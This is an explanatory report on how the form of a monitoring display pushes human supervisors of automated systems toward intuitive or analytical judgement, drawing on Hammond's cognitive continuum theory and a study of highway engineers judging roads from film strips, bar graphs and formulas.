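# How the display of a monitoring task leads human supervisors to judge by intuition or by analysis

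## Human supervisors, automated systems and two ways of judging

People supervise automated systems in power stations, aircraft, chemical plants and now also offices. They mostly cannot see the machinery or software itself, so they judge its state from a display, which may be a panel of gauges, a graph, a row of icons or a single light. Psychologists who study judgement and specialists in human factors (the study of how people and equipment work together) have investigated how the form of the display affects whether supervisors go by a quick impression or reason step by step.

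In an invented example, a supervisor in a chemical plant looks after a vessel that must stay below 85 °C, and the pump that drives its cooling water is wearing out. At ten-minute intervals the vessel reaches 71.0, 71.6, 72.8 and 74.6 °C. If she has those figures in a table, she can subtract to find rises of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 degrees. If each rise keeps exceeding the last by 0.6 degrees, the next readings will be 77.0, 80.0, 83.6 and 87.8 °C, so she has between 30 and 40 minutes before the vessel gets too hot. She rings maintenance, and can explain afterwards why she did not shut the vessel down at once. If she has a graph, she sees a line bending upwards, thinks it looks wrong and opens the cooling valve further, without estimating how much time is left. If she has only a red light that comes on at 80 °C, she does nothing for another 20 minutes and then looks up the procedure for high temperature.

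A late start like the one in the red-light case can also occur in hospitals. According to *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* (2020), plotting a patient's vital signs over time often gives warning before any of them reaches its alert limit.

None of the three reactions is inevitable. She could measure the graph with a ruler, or glance at the table and panic. In *Judgement and Decision Making in Dynamic Tasks*, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond (1988) accepted that numbers can lead to hasty judgements and that people can analyse a picture endlessly. He claimed that the features of a task tend to encourage one kind of judgement without forcing it, which he called inducement.

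### What automation leaves to the person

In this report, a supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and steps in when needed, without controlling it continuously. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explained the name by comparing the arrangement to management. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer does the work of the staff. Strictly speaking, the computer must also close the control loop, which means that it repeatedly measures the process through sensors, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference. The person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then.

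The idea grew out of spaceflight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it moment by moment. According to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), Thomas Sheridan therefore proposed dividing control between the ground crew and the machines on board. The paper reproduces a scale of Sheridan's with ten levels for dividing control. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves; at the next, it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.

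Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. In the short essay *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because a supervisor who has noticed something odd still has to decide what it means. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

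That lift operator can see the passenger, but most supervisors have no direct view of what they supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy write that in supervisory control the person always sees and acts through the computer, and may not know whether it is correcting itself from feedback or carrying out a fixed sequence. In air defence, the gun crews whom Hawley and colleagues describe found their targets by sight and sound, whereas operators of the Patriot missile system watch a screen on which a computer has already classified each track. In both Gulf wars Patriot units intercepted ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. They also fired on their own side's aircraft, to an extent that Hawley and colleagues call unacceptable and attribute to misclassified tracks.

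In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves the operator two jobs, which are to check that the system is working correctly and to call for help or take over when it is not. An operator who takes over depends heavily on the display. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act quickly has had no such preparation and decides with minimal information. The automation can make this harder by hiding a developing fault. In the example above, an automatic controller might have opened the cooling valve a little further each time the pump weakened, keeping the temperature flat until the valve was fully open. The trend then stays hidden until nobody can control it, which Bainbridge called camouflage.

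People still supervise automated systems, as they did in the control rooms of the 1980s. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as a person actively monitoring a system's operation and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It applies this definition to systems that decide on welfare benefits, credit or job applications, whether or not they use AI.

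### Intuition, analysis and mixtures of the two

In ordinary speech intuition has a mystique, and Hammond spent a good part of *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory* (1980) complaining that psychologists used the word constantly and seldom defined it. His own remedy was to describe it by properties. Intuition is fast judgement with little conscious control, whose steps the person cannot fully retrace. Analysis is slow, conscious, step-by-step judgement that the person can retrace and defend. The 1988 paper sets out the contrast in more detail:

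| Property | Intuition | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | rapid | slow |
| Conscious control | low | high |
| Awareness of the process | low | high |
| How the information combines | weighted average | a principle specific to the task |
| Errors | normally distributed (a bell curve) | few, but large |
| Confidence | high in the answer, low in the method | low in the answer, high in the method |

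An observer can check much of this by timing the supervisor, asking her to go back over her steps, collecting her errors over many trials, and having her rate her confidence in the answer and in the method separately. The chemical plant example explains the confidence row. With the table, the supervisor trusts her subtraction but knows that the forecast depends on an assumption about how the rise will continue. With the graph, she is sure that something is wrong but would have trouble saying how she knows.

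The idea that the two ways of judging produce different errors comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist whose work Hammond built on. Brunswik compared reasoning to a railway junction, where every track is precise but one wrong switch sends the train to a completely different place. A supervisor who copies her figures from the wrong vessel's column may do the arithmetic perfectly and still get an answer that is far from correct. In Brunswik's account, intuition combines many imperfect pieces of information at once, so it is seldom exact but also seldom wildly wrong.

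Simple statistics shows why blending has this effect. If four thermometers have independent errors, each with a typical size (standard deviation) of 2 degrees, their average has a typical error of 2/√4, or 1 degree. If one thermometer is off by 8 degrees, the average moves by only 2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four thermometers share.

Hammond used the term quasirationality for judgement that mixes features of intuition and analysis. He thought it the most common form of judgement and close to what people mean by common sense. The supervisor might calculate the rate of rise, a step she can defend, and then decide by feel whether the pump will last until the end of the shift. Hammond's cognitive continuum theory is named for the range between intuition and analysis, in which judgement varies by degrees and the features of the task influence where it falls.

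Hammond found that some researchers ranked intuition above analysis and others ranked it below. Admirers of intuition pointed to experts who solve physics problems quickly with little deliberate planning. Critics pointed to experiments in which people's estimates broke the rules of probability. Hammond objected that both camps measured intuition against what an analytical model would have produced, when there is not always one model that is the right standard. He used an example from Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, in which a company reports unusually large losses. The best forecast is a return towards the average if the process behind the company's results is stable, but even worse losses if the management and the market are deteriorating. Somebody has to judge which situation applies before statistics can supply a correct answer. A supervisor looking at one high reading has to make the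 same kind of judgement, since the reading may be noise or the start of a failure.

Hammond concluded that every form of judgement has its own risks and benefits. He seems right not to settle by definition which form is better. However, his conclusion does not show that intuition ever beats analysis on a real task, which only measurement can establish.

### Cues and the criterion

To score a judgement, researchers need to know what information the person had and what was actually true. Suppose a shopper wants to know whether a melon is ripe. She cannot see inside it, but she can judge by the colour of its rind, the smell of its stalk end, its firmness and its weight. Each of these is a cue, a piece of information from which a person infers something they cannot see directly. The melon's actual ripeness, which she discovers when she cuts it open, is the criterion, meaning the true state or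 outcome against which a judgement is scored.

No cue is foolproof, since some ripe melons have no smell and some fragrant ones are too old to eat. Cues can also substitute for one another, so a shopper who can't smell because of a cold can still press the melon and weigh it. Brunswik regarded this substitution as central to perception. It is also why the averaging described in the previous section works.

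For the supervisor in the plant, the temperature readings are cues and the condition of the pump is the criterion. Unlike the shopper, who can pick up the melon, the supervisor sees only the cues that somebody decided to put on the screen.

### Surface and depth

Hammond distinguished a system's depth features from its surface features. Depth features are the relations among the system's variables, such as how pump speed affects flow and how flow affects temperature. Surface features are the way those variables appear to the supervisor. Engineers take great care over the depth features because the system has to work. Hammond thought they had generally chosen the surface features arbitrarily, but he did not much blame them, because nobody knew exactly how displays and judgement were related.

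The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows what can happen when surface and depth do not match. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. That assumption was sound in normal running, but that morning it was false, and cooling water drained out through the valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The light worked correctly throughout, but it was only a cue to the valve's position, and the operators treated it as a direct reading.

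Because the two layers are separate, a designer can replace a column of digits with a line or a coloured shape without changing any pipes or pumps. Experimenters also rely on being able to change only the display. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people to identify the state of a system from either digits or a polygon, then cut the time available to as little as a quarter of each person's own average. Such a comparison can isolate the effect of format if both displays carry the same information.

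The proviso matters for the opening example. The table and the graph contain the same four readings, so they differ only in their surface features. The red light shows only whether the temperature has passed 80 °C. A supervisor may do worse with the light because of its form or because it leaves out the other information, and an experiment that compares only the light with the table cannot separate the two explanations.

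### Tasks that change while the person decides

Supervision is a dynamic task, which means that its state changes both by itself and through the person's actions, and that it needs a series of decisions. Choosing a melon takes a single judgement, and the melon doesn't change while the shopper decides or because of her choice. A supervisor has to decide while the vessel is warming. When she opens the cooling valve, the temperature may keep rising for some minutes before the extra water takes effect, and if she opens the valve further in the meantime, she may overcool the batch. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved there smoothly, while for inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target.

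Delay also makes judgements harder to score. The criterion is fixed in a one-off judgement, but in a dynamic task the supervisor's actions can change it. A forecast that the vessel will reach 85 °C in 35 minutes, for example, may turn out wrong because the supervisor acted on it. Hammond wrote in 1988 that virtually all research on judgement had used static tasks, and compared himself and his colleagues to explorers carrying well-tested equipment into new territory. He also conceded that nobody had properly tested his theory as a whole.

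### Two questions

Hammond's theory leaves two questions for experiments to answer. The first is whether changing the display moves people towards intuition or towards analysis. The second is whether people become more or less accurate when they judge in the way the display encourages.

A display that helps supervisors respond faster may not help them judge more accurately. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (2020), a review, describes a simulation in which participants used either a conventional patient monitor or a graphical display of the lungs. With the graphical display, they detected and treated two of the five problems significantly faster, and one of those two more accurately as well. They made more wrong diagnoses on two other problems, though that difference was not statistically significant.

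Hammond predicted that supervisors would judge more accurately when they think in the way their display encourages. This is easy to accept for displays that encourage analysis. But it also means that when a display encourages intuition, a supervisor who relies on intuition should be more accurate than one who stops to work out the answer, which Hammond admitted defies common sense.

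## How task features draw people toward intuition or analysis

Hammond described tasks separately from judgements so that he could test his prediction without circular reasoning. He used one list of features to predict how far a task would draw people toward intuition or analysis, and a different list to work out how intuitive or analytical their judgement actually was. Without this separation, a researcher could call a display intuitive because people judged it quickly, and then report that people judge intuitive displays quickly.

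### The theory step by step

Hammond argued in 1980 that judgement varies by degrees between intuition and analysis, which many philosophers and scientists had treated as rivals. He illustrated the point with a page from Charles Darwin's notebooks, on which Darwin had sketched evolution as a branching tree and reasoned in words about what the tree required.

Hammond also claimed that tasks vary by degrees, so a researcher can place a task on a scale according to how strongly its features favour intuition or analysis. Inducement means that a person's judgement tends to settle at about the same point on the scale from intuition to analysis as the task occupies on its own scale. Hammond's prediction about accuracy concerns mode-task match, the agreement between the kind of judgement a person uses and the kind the task induces.

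Surface and depth features can favour different modes of thinking. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, gave the example of a logic problem, whose depth features favour analysis however it is presented. A teacher can present it in logical symbols, as a computer program, in ordinary sentences, as a diagram or as pictures, with each form supporting analysis less than the one before. They expected the mode a task induces to be most predictable when surface and depth agree, and a mixture of intuition and analysis when they conflict. They also expected people to be most accurate when the two agree. This prediction is separate from the one about mode-task match because it concerns agreement between two layers of the task, regardless of how the person thinks.

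Matching the way people judge to the task should help because intuition and analysis fail under different conditions. Unlike a published formal model, a person doing analysis may lack a reading, apply the wrong theory, run out of time or drop a minus sign. These risks are greatest when the task offers many unclear cues and no agreed method, so a rough average of the cues may then work better. When a good method exists, a person who averages by feel loses the benefit of that method. Hammond and colleagues pointed out that researchers who score people against a formal model can never find that intuition beats it, because the model sets the highest possible score. They therefore proposed comparing the same person's intuition and analysis against an independent criterion.

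### The eleven features

In the 1988 paper, Hammond listed eleven features:

| Task feature | Favours intuition | Favours analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | more than five | few |
| Measurement of cues | by eye or ear | by a reliable instrument |
| Distribution of cue values | continuous and widely varying | separate values, such as on or off |
| Redundancy | cues largely repeat one another | cues overlap little |
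| Decomposition | the task arrives whole | the task arrives split into parts |
| Certainty | low | high |
| Relation of cues to criterion | linear | nonlinear |
| Weighting | cues matter about equally | some cues matter much more |
| Organising principle | the person has none | the person has one |
| Display | all cues at once | one cue after another |
| Time | brief | long |

Hammond's *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research* (1986) supplies most of the reasons why task features draw people toward intuition or analysis. One such feature is whether the person has an organising principle, which is a rule for turning cues into a judgement, such as "subtract each reading from the next". Someone who has a rule can follow it step by step and report the steps. Hammond expected someone without a rule to average the cues, giving some more weight than others without being aware of it.

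Averaging is a good fallback because it stays fairly accurate even when the weights are wrong. In Hammond and colleagues' highway study, the best-weighted combination of ten road measurements had a correlation of .81 with accident rates, after a correction for overfitting. With equal weights, the correlation was still .67. This explains the entries for weighting and linearity. If the cues matter about equally and the outcome changes in proportion to each one, an average is close to the right answer. But if, for example, water flow matters only when a valve is open, an average misleads and the person needs the specific rule.

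The effect of the number of cues depends on whether the display shows them all at once or one at a time. Hammond noted that people can multiply two cues, but not five or six unless they see them one at a time. When all the cues are on the screen at once, a supervisor's attention moves from one to another, and she may rely on a different mix of them each time she looks.

Measurement by eye is largely unconscious, and a supervisor who thinks a line looks steep may see it differently an hour later. If an instrument measures the slope, she doesn't have to estimate it. Continuous values also require less cognitive control than on-off values. Misreading 71 °C as 72 °C does little harm because the two temperatures mean nearly the same thing, but misreading "open" as "closed" can reverse her answer.

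A supervisor can switch between redundant cues without noticing, but she has to account for every cue if each adds something new. Decomposing the task makes her think about its parts in turn. For example, a form with one question about how fast the temperature is rising, and then another about how long a repair would take, leads her to answer each separately and give a reason for each answer.

Certainty matters because careful work helps only if there is a dependable answer to find. Time matters because making a calculation takes longer than forming an impression. The 1984 list of ten features did not include time.

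Some of these reasons are better than others. A supervisor can see how many cues there are, but not whether they relate linearly to the pump's condition. The argument about linearity and weighting explains why averaging would succeed, but not why anyone would choose it. People might learn from their results that averaging works, but Hammond and colleagues offered their list for tasks without feedback. Experts may already know that it works. The difficulty also affects the match prediction. If a task counts as intuition-inducing partly because averaging works on it, then averaging succeeds there partly by definition.

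Such a list of task features depends heavily on argument, as the disagreement over familiarity shows. Hammond included familiarity in 1986 and said that familiar material favours analysis, because people know a rule for it. Ayal, Rusou and colleagues (2015), in *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality*, drew on the highway study but described intuitive tasks as highly familiar. Both ideas are plausible, since a supervisor who has looked after one pump for ten years may know the manual by heart and also recognise trouble at a glance.

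The list also leaves out the stakes. Hammond quoted earlier researchers who held that people become more analytical when a decision is important, when it is irreversible and when they are responsible for it. He admitted that his tables included none of these conditions. All three can apply to a supervisor considering shutting down a reactor.

### One screen, placed twice

Suppose the supervisor in the chemical plant has to judge how worn the cooling pump is. Her screen has twelve unnumbered bars for temperatures, flow, pressure, vibration and so on. They all move at once, and several rise and fall together. She reads their heights by eye, the job isn't split into parts, and she has no rule for combining the readings. She has other vessels to watch, so she spends 20 seconds on this judgment. Suppose also that each sign of wear adds a little to the evidence, that no sign counts for much more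 than the others, and that even experts often misjudge how long a worn pump will last. All eleven task features then favor intuition.

A designer replaces the bars with three pages, using readings that seldom move together. Each page shows one reading in digits, marks it as inside or outside its limit, and includes a question about it. Under a rule on the last page, the supervisor must ring maintenance if two of the three readings are outside their limits. The plant also gives some of her vessels to a colleague, so she has two minutes. These changes move eight features to the analytical side: the number of cues, their measurement, distribution and redundancy, the decomposition of the task, the organising principle, the order of display and the time.

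Certainty, linearity and weighting have not changed, because they depend on the pump rather than the display. Eight features favour analysis and three favour intuition, so Hammond would expect quasirational judgement that leans towards analysis.

The new screen may be worse. The designer removed nine cues, one of which might have given the earliest sign of a failing bearing. The two-out-of-three rule also treats a reading just past its limit like one far past it. The depth features of this task favour intuition, while the new screen's surface features favour analysis, so the theory implies that the supervisor would judge the pump more accurately from the twelve bars.

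The count of eight to three also gives every feature equal weight. If an emergency left the supervisor only five seconds, she could not read three pages, and the time limit alone might outweigh everything the designer had done.

### An index for tasks

Hammond and colleagues turned the list into numbers for a study of 21 highway engineers. The engineers judged the attractiveness, safety and traffic capacity of rural roads. The researchers chose these three tasks because their depth features favoured intuition, a mixture of intuition and analysis, and analysis, respectively. The engineers judged each quality once from film strips, once from bar graphs and once by writing a formula, for nine conditions in all.

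For each condition the researchers added up eight measures:

- the number of cues
- the average correlation among the cues
- the reliability with which people or instruments measured the cues
- how far the task came already split into parts
- whether the engineer had an organising principle
- how nonlinear the best rule was
- how unequal its weights were
- how well it predicted the criterion

They set reliability to 1 for the bar graphs and formulas. For the film strips they estimated it from how well several experts agreed when they read the cues by eye. A higher total means that the task should draw people further towards analysis:

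| | Film strips | Bar graphs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Safety | 5.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| Capacity | 7.0 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

The scores within every row and column fall in the order the researchers wanted, but the diagonal comparisons are stranger. Writing a formula for attractiveness scores 4.1 and judging safety from a film scores 5.4, so an engineer with paper, pencil and a calculator is supposedly under less pressure to analyse than one watching a film. This happens because changing from attractiveness to capacity adds about 5 points on average, while changing from film to formula adds only about 2. Simply summing the measures gives depth features more influence if more of the measures happen to vary with depth, even though a sum looks neutral.

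Hammond and colleagues said they added the measures together because they had no information about the relative power of the features, and adding was the simplest and most robust method. Hammond repeated in 1986 that the theory did not rank the features and had no rule for combining them. His 1988 paper, however, made this provisional method part of the theory by relying on the principle that a change in one feature can substitute for a change in any other. He gave no measurements of single features to support that principle.

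Hammond and colleagues used the surface and depth scores to compare three models of how features combine. In one, the features add up; in another, people analyse only if every feature favours analysis; in the third, one such feature is enough. All three models explained between 45 and 48 per cent of the variation in how the engineers judged, so the data could not distinguish them. The researchers kept addition because it was the simplest. The models lead to different advice for a control room. If every feature has to favour analysis, for example, giving a hurried supervisor better figures will not lead them to analyse, because the time pressure still favours intuition.

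The index omitted three of the eleven features: the distribution of cue values, the order of display and time. Omitting time matters because the engineers spent an average of 64 seconds on each film strip and 19 on each bar graph. According to the list, the extra time should have drawn the film watchers towards analysis, but the film strips were meant to encourage intuition.

The study also tested nonlinearity only weakly. Although the capacity figures came from a nonlinear procedure in an engineering manual, a linear equation accounted for 95 per cent of their variation.

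### The lens model equation

The researchers also had to measure how the engineers judged, and one of their tools was the lens model equation. It breaks a person's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Suppose the supervisor rates the wear of forty pumps, and mechanics then take the pumps apart and measure it. Each symbol is a correlation across the forty pumps:

- r is her accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and the measured wear.
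- Re is how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the measured wear. It depends on the environment, hence the e.
- Rs is how well a linear combination of the same cues predicts her own ratings. The s stands for subject, and researchers usually read Rs as consistency.
- G is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. It is high if she uses the cues in the way that they really relate to wear, so researchers read it as knowledge.
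- C is the correlation between what the two linear combinations leave unexplained in the wear and in her ratings.

If C is 0, G is .95, Re is .90 and her consistency is .80, her accuracy is .95 × .90 × .80, or .68. If her consistency falls to .60, her accuracy falls to .51. The drop occurs because she applies her knowledge less steadily, though she knows as much about pumps as before and the pumps are no harder to predict.

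The equation also shows when intuition is more accurate than analysis. A formula always gives the same answer for the same cues, so if she writes a linear one, Rs is 1 and her accuracy is G × .90. Her judgement by eye, with a consistency of .80, is more accurate than the formula only if writing it down lowers G below .76. Because analysis is more consistent, it is less accurate than intuition only if the person leaves out enough of what she knows or gets enough of it wrong.

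The meaning of Rs depends on C. Suppose her consistency is .60 because she also listens to the pump, whose noise nobody recorded as a cue. If what she hears gives a C of .5, the second half of the equation adds .17 and her accuracy rises from .51 to .69. She would look inconsistent because the researcher's list of cues was incomplete.

### An index for judgements

Hammond and colleagues combined four measures to place each engineer's judgement between intuition and analysis. The first was consistency. The second was nonlinearity, or how much better a model of the engineer's judgements fitted when it included squared cues and interactions between cues. The third was how peaked the distribution of errors was, with a sharp peak and a few extreme errors counted as a sign of analysis. The fourth was the engineer's confidence in his method minus his confidence in his answer. For example, an engineer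 who rates his confidence in his method at 8 out of 10 and in his answer at 5 scores +3, which counts as analytical.

The researchers rescaled each of the four measures within each engineer and added them with equal weight, so each score is relative to the engineer's other conditions. An engineer who guessed in all nine conditions would still have one that counted as his most analytical. This makes the match between task and judgement hard to interpret, because the researchers measured it as the distance between the task index and the judgement index, and that distance depends on how they lined up the two scales.

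The theory only weakly supports the confidence measure. The lists from 1984 and 1988 link intuition to high confidence in the answer, but Hammond predicted in 1986 that people who judge intuitively would have low confidence in their judgements.

Consistency raises a more serious problem, because the researchers measured it in two ways. For film strips and bar graphs they used Rs. A formula has no random variation, so for formulas they worked out from each engineer's explanations what he had meant to write, and correlated the answers of that intended formula with those of the one he handed in. The two measures are probably not comparable, although the researchers considered them so. An engineer who writes down the formula he intended gets a perfect score even if the formula is poor. A perfect score is much less likely for an engineer judging from film strips, because Rs is lowered by small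 inconsistencies in his judgement and by his use of anything in the film that the researchers did not record. Part of the apparent move towards analysis in the formula condition may therefore come from the change of measure.

Repeated judgements would have checked consistency more directly. The engineers judged some roads twice, but they recognised roads from the films, which made their judgements look more consistent than they were. The researchers left those figures out of the comparison.

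The change of measure cannot explain all of the results, because the researchers used Rs for both film strips and bar graphs and also found signs of the predicted order when comparing the three tasks within one kind of display. A good check would be to drop consistency from the index and see how much inducement remains.

Consistency (Rs) also affects both measures compared in the match test. A higher Rs makes an engineer look more analytical on the index and, by the lens model equation, makes him more accurate. Other things being equal, this favours the match prediction on tasks meant for analysis and counts against it on tasks meant for intuition. The study's results fit that pattern, since support for mode-task match was weak overall and the prediction failed for attractiveness.

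### Rival accounts of intuition and analysis

Dual-process theories propose two kinds of mental process, one fast, automatic and associative, the other slow, conscious and rule-based. The theories differ on how the two work together. In some, a person selects one at the start; in others, both run at the same time and compete. In the version that Ayal and colleagues describe as traditional, a fast impression comes first and slow reasoning may override it, so errors persist when people don't check the impression carefully.

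Quasirational judgement fits either kind of theory. When the supervisor calculates the rate of rise and then decides by feel, a dual-process theorist could say that she used one process after the other. The judgement index cannot show which theory is right, because the researchers calculated each score from about forty roads. An engineer who reasoned carefully about half the roads and guessed the rest could get the same middling score as one who mixed intuition and analysis on every road.

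Dual-process theories are more specific than Hammond's about what happens inside a single judgement, such as a conflict between a first impression and a later calculation, but less specific about the task. Ayal and colleagues, who work in the dual-process tradition, complain that earlier research mostly studied thinking styles apart from the tasks people were doing. Hammond argued in the 1988 paper that at any moment people look either for a pattern or for relations between quantities, with no compromise between the two, so not everything in Hammond's theory is a matter of degree.

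In another family of models, every decision relies on an automatic process that combines information. The psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed that people automatically form a picture of the whole situation, weighing many cues together within moments and without calculating. Deliberation makes people search further, check a reading again or change the information they are considering, but the automatic process still settles the decision. On this account, a table and a written procedure would make the supervisor examine more readings and recheck them, but she would still not calculate her final decision.

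These models are consistent with Hammond's view that fast judgement can weigh many cues. Their account of analysis differs from his and does not easily fit the formula condition. Automatic integration may have helped an engineer choose the weights in his formula, but arithmetic then produced the answers.

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued, against both, that gut feelings use a few pieces of information and ignore the rest. If he is right, a supervisor shown twelve bars may be using only one or two, and so losing the protection that averaging gives. Ratings alone might not reveal this, because when cues are highly redundant, a judgement based on one can be close to an average of them all.

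Evidence for mode-task match would not show which of these accounts is right, because dual-process theorists can predict it too, as Ayal and colleagues did. In one experiment they told 81 students either that research favours intuitive decisions or that it favours logical ones, then gave them six problems that often produce biased answers. One problem tested whether people prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because 9 is the bigger number. Students told that research favours logic gave biased answers 47 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for those told that it favours intuition. The problems had answers that followed from rules, so this result fits mode-task match, but it also fits the simpler idea that analysis is always better.

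Ayal and colleagues' other experiment could separate the two ideas because it included both a task meant for intuition, judging faces, and an analytical one, multiplication. Encouraging people to think intuitively improved their performance on faces and harmed it on multiplication, and encouraging them to think analytically did the reverse. The researchers scored both tasks by counting contradictions, such as rating A above B and B above C, but C above A. These scores measured coherence rather than accuracy, since a person could avoid every contradiction and still be wrong about the faces. The researchers also told people how to think, so the experiment does not show whether the tasks alone would have led them to intuition or analysis.

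## Pictures, graphs, numbers and formulas

In their highway study, Hammond and colleagues varied the task and mostly let the engineers judge as they saw fit. The study is therefore a better test of whether a task induces intuition or analysis than an experiment in which researchers tell people how to think. The researchers reported the study in 1984 and published a version in 1987. The 21 engineers each spent about 20 hours on it and judged the same 40 stretches of two-lane rural road in Colorado.

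### Forty roads in three formats

A film strip showed one to three miles of road in about 100 pictures, and the engineer then rated the road from 1 to 10. A bar graph showed eight, nine or ten measurements of the same road, depending on the quality he was judging, and gave the figure for each. The safety graph, for example, included lane width and the number of curves per mile. With the bar graphs, he predicted capacity in vehicles per hour and safety in accidents per million vehicle miles instead of using the 10-point scale. In the formula condition, the researchers gave him only the names of the same measurements, without showing him any roads, and asked for a formula that would work on any two-lane rural road.

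The criterion for attractiveness was a set of ratings and rankings by 91 citizens who had seen pictures of the roads. The criterion for safety was each road's accident rate over seven years, and the criterion for capacity was the figure that a standard engineering manual gives for a road with the same measurements.

The engineers' remarks suggest that the three qualities called for different kinds of thinking. One said that if anybody asked how he had judged attractiveness, he would have to say he didn't know. Another, working on capacity, recalled that multiplying a maximum by a series of factors was "a legal way to go about it", though he had forgotten most of the numbers.

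Each engineer's task index was correlated with their judgement index across the nine conditions. The correlation was positive for 19 of the 21 engineers and averaged .506, so tasks tended to induce the matching kind of judgement, but not consistently. On attractiveness, for instance, eight engineers were most intuitive with the film strips, more analytical with the bar graphs and most analytical with the formula, as predicted. If the format had no effect, three or four of the 21 would be expected to show that order by chance.

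The researchers also compared the effects of the display and the underlying task. Changing the display from one extreme to the other moved the engineers' judgement about as far as changing the question they had to answer. For each point on the task index, surface features moved their judgement by .599 points and depth features by .244, but the index varied much less with the display than with the quality judged. Multiplying each weight by its range gives about 1.3 points for surface and 1.2 for depth. This result is useful to a designer, who can usually change a supervisor's display but not the question she has to answer.

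The fixed order of the formats weakens all these comparisons. Every engineer saw the film strips first, then the bar graphs, and wrote the formulas last, with at least a week between formats. The researchers chose this order because earlier work had shown that analysing a set of cues influences people's later intuitive judgements, but that judging intuitively does not influence later analysis. However, engineers who became more systematic over the weeks as they got used to the study would have shown the same shift from intuition to analysis. Practice may also have made the formulas more accurate than if the engineers had written them first.

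### How a formula goes wrong

Brunswik had warned that analysis produces rare but large errors, and two of the engineers supplied clear examples. One wrote a safety formula that gave each of ten measurements a weight of .10. He then raised the weights of the important ones to .12 and meant to lower those of the less important ones to .08, but he wrote .8, so the less important measurements counted most. His formula's predictions correlated only .071 with the accident rates, and their average error was 44.2 on a scale he intended to run from 0 to 32.

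The other engineer meant to subtract several factors from a maximum capacity of 2,500 vehicles per hour but put in one minus sign too many. His predictions correlated at −.574 with the true capacities, making him the least accurate engineer on that task. When the researchers corrected this error and a smaller one, the correlation rose to .879 and he became the most accurate.

More than a third of the formulas contained an error, but the effect depended on the task. For the eight faulty attractiveness formulas, the median correlation between the answers before and after correction was .997, so the errors barely changed the answers. The median was .715 for safety and .668 for capacity. The attractiveness cues overlapped a great deal, with an average correlation of .56, and most engineers added them up. When cues overlap that much, giving one of them too much weight changes the total very little,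 but errors in the capacity formulas were not limited in this way.

Both engineers could have found their mistakes by trying the formula on one familiar road. A colleague can also check a written formula, but not an impression of a film strip. Analysis didn't have this advantage in the study, because each engineer worked alone and the researchers scored what he handed in. The study may therefore underrate analysis in workplaces where people check one another's calculations, though it may be fair to analysis where a supervisor works alone.

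### Where the accuracy predictions failed

Hammond and colleagues expected the engineers to be most accurate when the display suited the underlying task. The results matched that prediction for only one of the three qualities:

| Quality judged | Predicted order, most accurate first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness | film strips, bar graphs, formula | the reverse |
| Safety | bar graphs, then the other two in either order | no reliable order |
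| Capacity | formula, bar graphs, film strips | broadly as predicted |

Across all nine conditions, agreement between surface and depth correlated only slightly with accuracy (about .18). The match between mode and task predicted accuracy somewhat better. The further an engineer's judgement index lay from the task index, the less accurate he was, with an average correlation of about −.37. But when the researchers looked at each quality separately, again only the results for capacity supported the prediction. For safety, no more engineers fitted the prediction than would be expected by chance, and for attractiveness the results went in the opposite direction.

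The researchers put more stress on the finding that 11 of 20 engineers judged capacity more accurately from the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formulas. So did 11 of 21 for safety, but only 3 of 21 for attractiveness. The researchers concluded, correctly, that other ways of judging can be more accurate than analysis. However, an engineer counted towards these totals if he did better with either the film strips or the bar graphs than with his formula. If the format made no difference, two in three engineers would do so by chance, or about 13 of 20. The count for capacity was slightly lower than that, so it does not show that engineers generally judged capacity better without a formula.

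On the attractiveness task, 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with a formula, which was surprising because intuition should have been more accurate there. Hammond and colleagues explained this by looking at the formulas. None of the engineers had ever tried to calculate beauty, so they could think of nothing better than adding up the factors, and 15 of them wrote a plain weighted sum. The citizens' ratings also behaved almost exactly like a weighted sum of the cues. The engineers had therefore written down the rule that people seem to use when they judge scenery by eye, and the formula applied it consistently.

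This explanation is convincing, but there is another that the researchers did not discuss. The formulas needed numbers for cues such as colour and vegetation. The researchers got these by averaging the ratings of 14 citizens who had watched the film strips and who belonged to the panel that supplied the criterion. The formulas therefore used the averaged impressions of 14 people, while an engineer watching the film had only his own. Part of the formulas' advantage over the film strips may come from averaging other people's intuitions rather than from analysis. This cannot explain why the formulas also beat the bar graphs, which used the same ratings.

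### Icons and numbers

*Cognitive adaptation and its consequences* (Dunwoody et al., 2000) later tested the theory on a task closer to supervision, in which people assessed threats by combining several cues. The researchers varied the surface of the task by showing the cues as icons or as numbers, and its depth by changing how the cues related to the threat.

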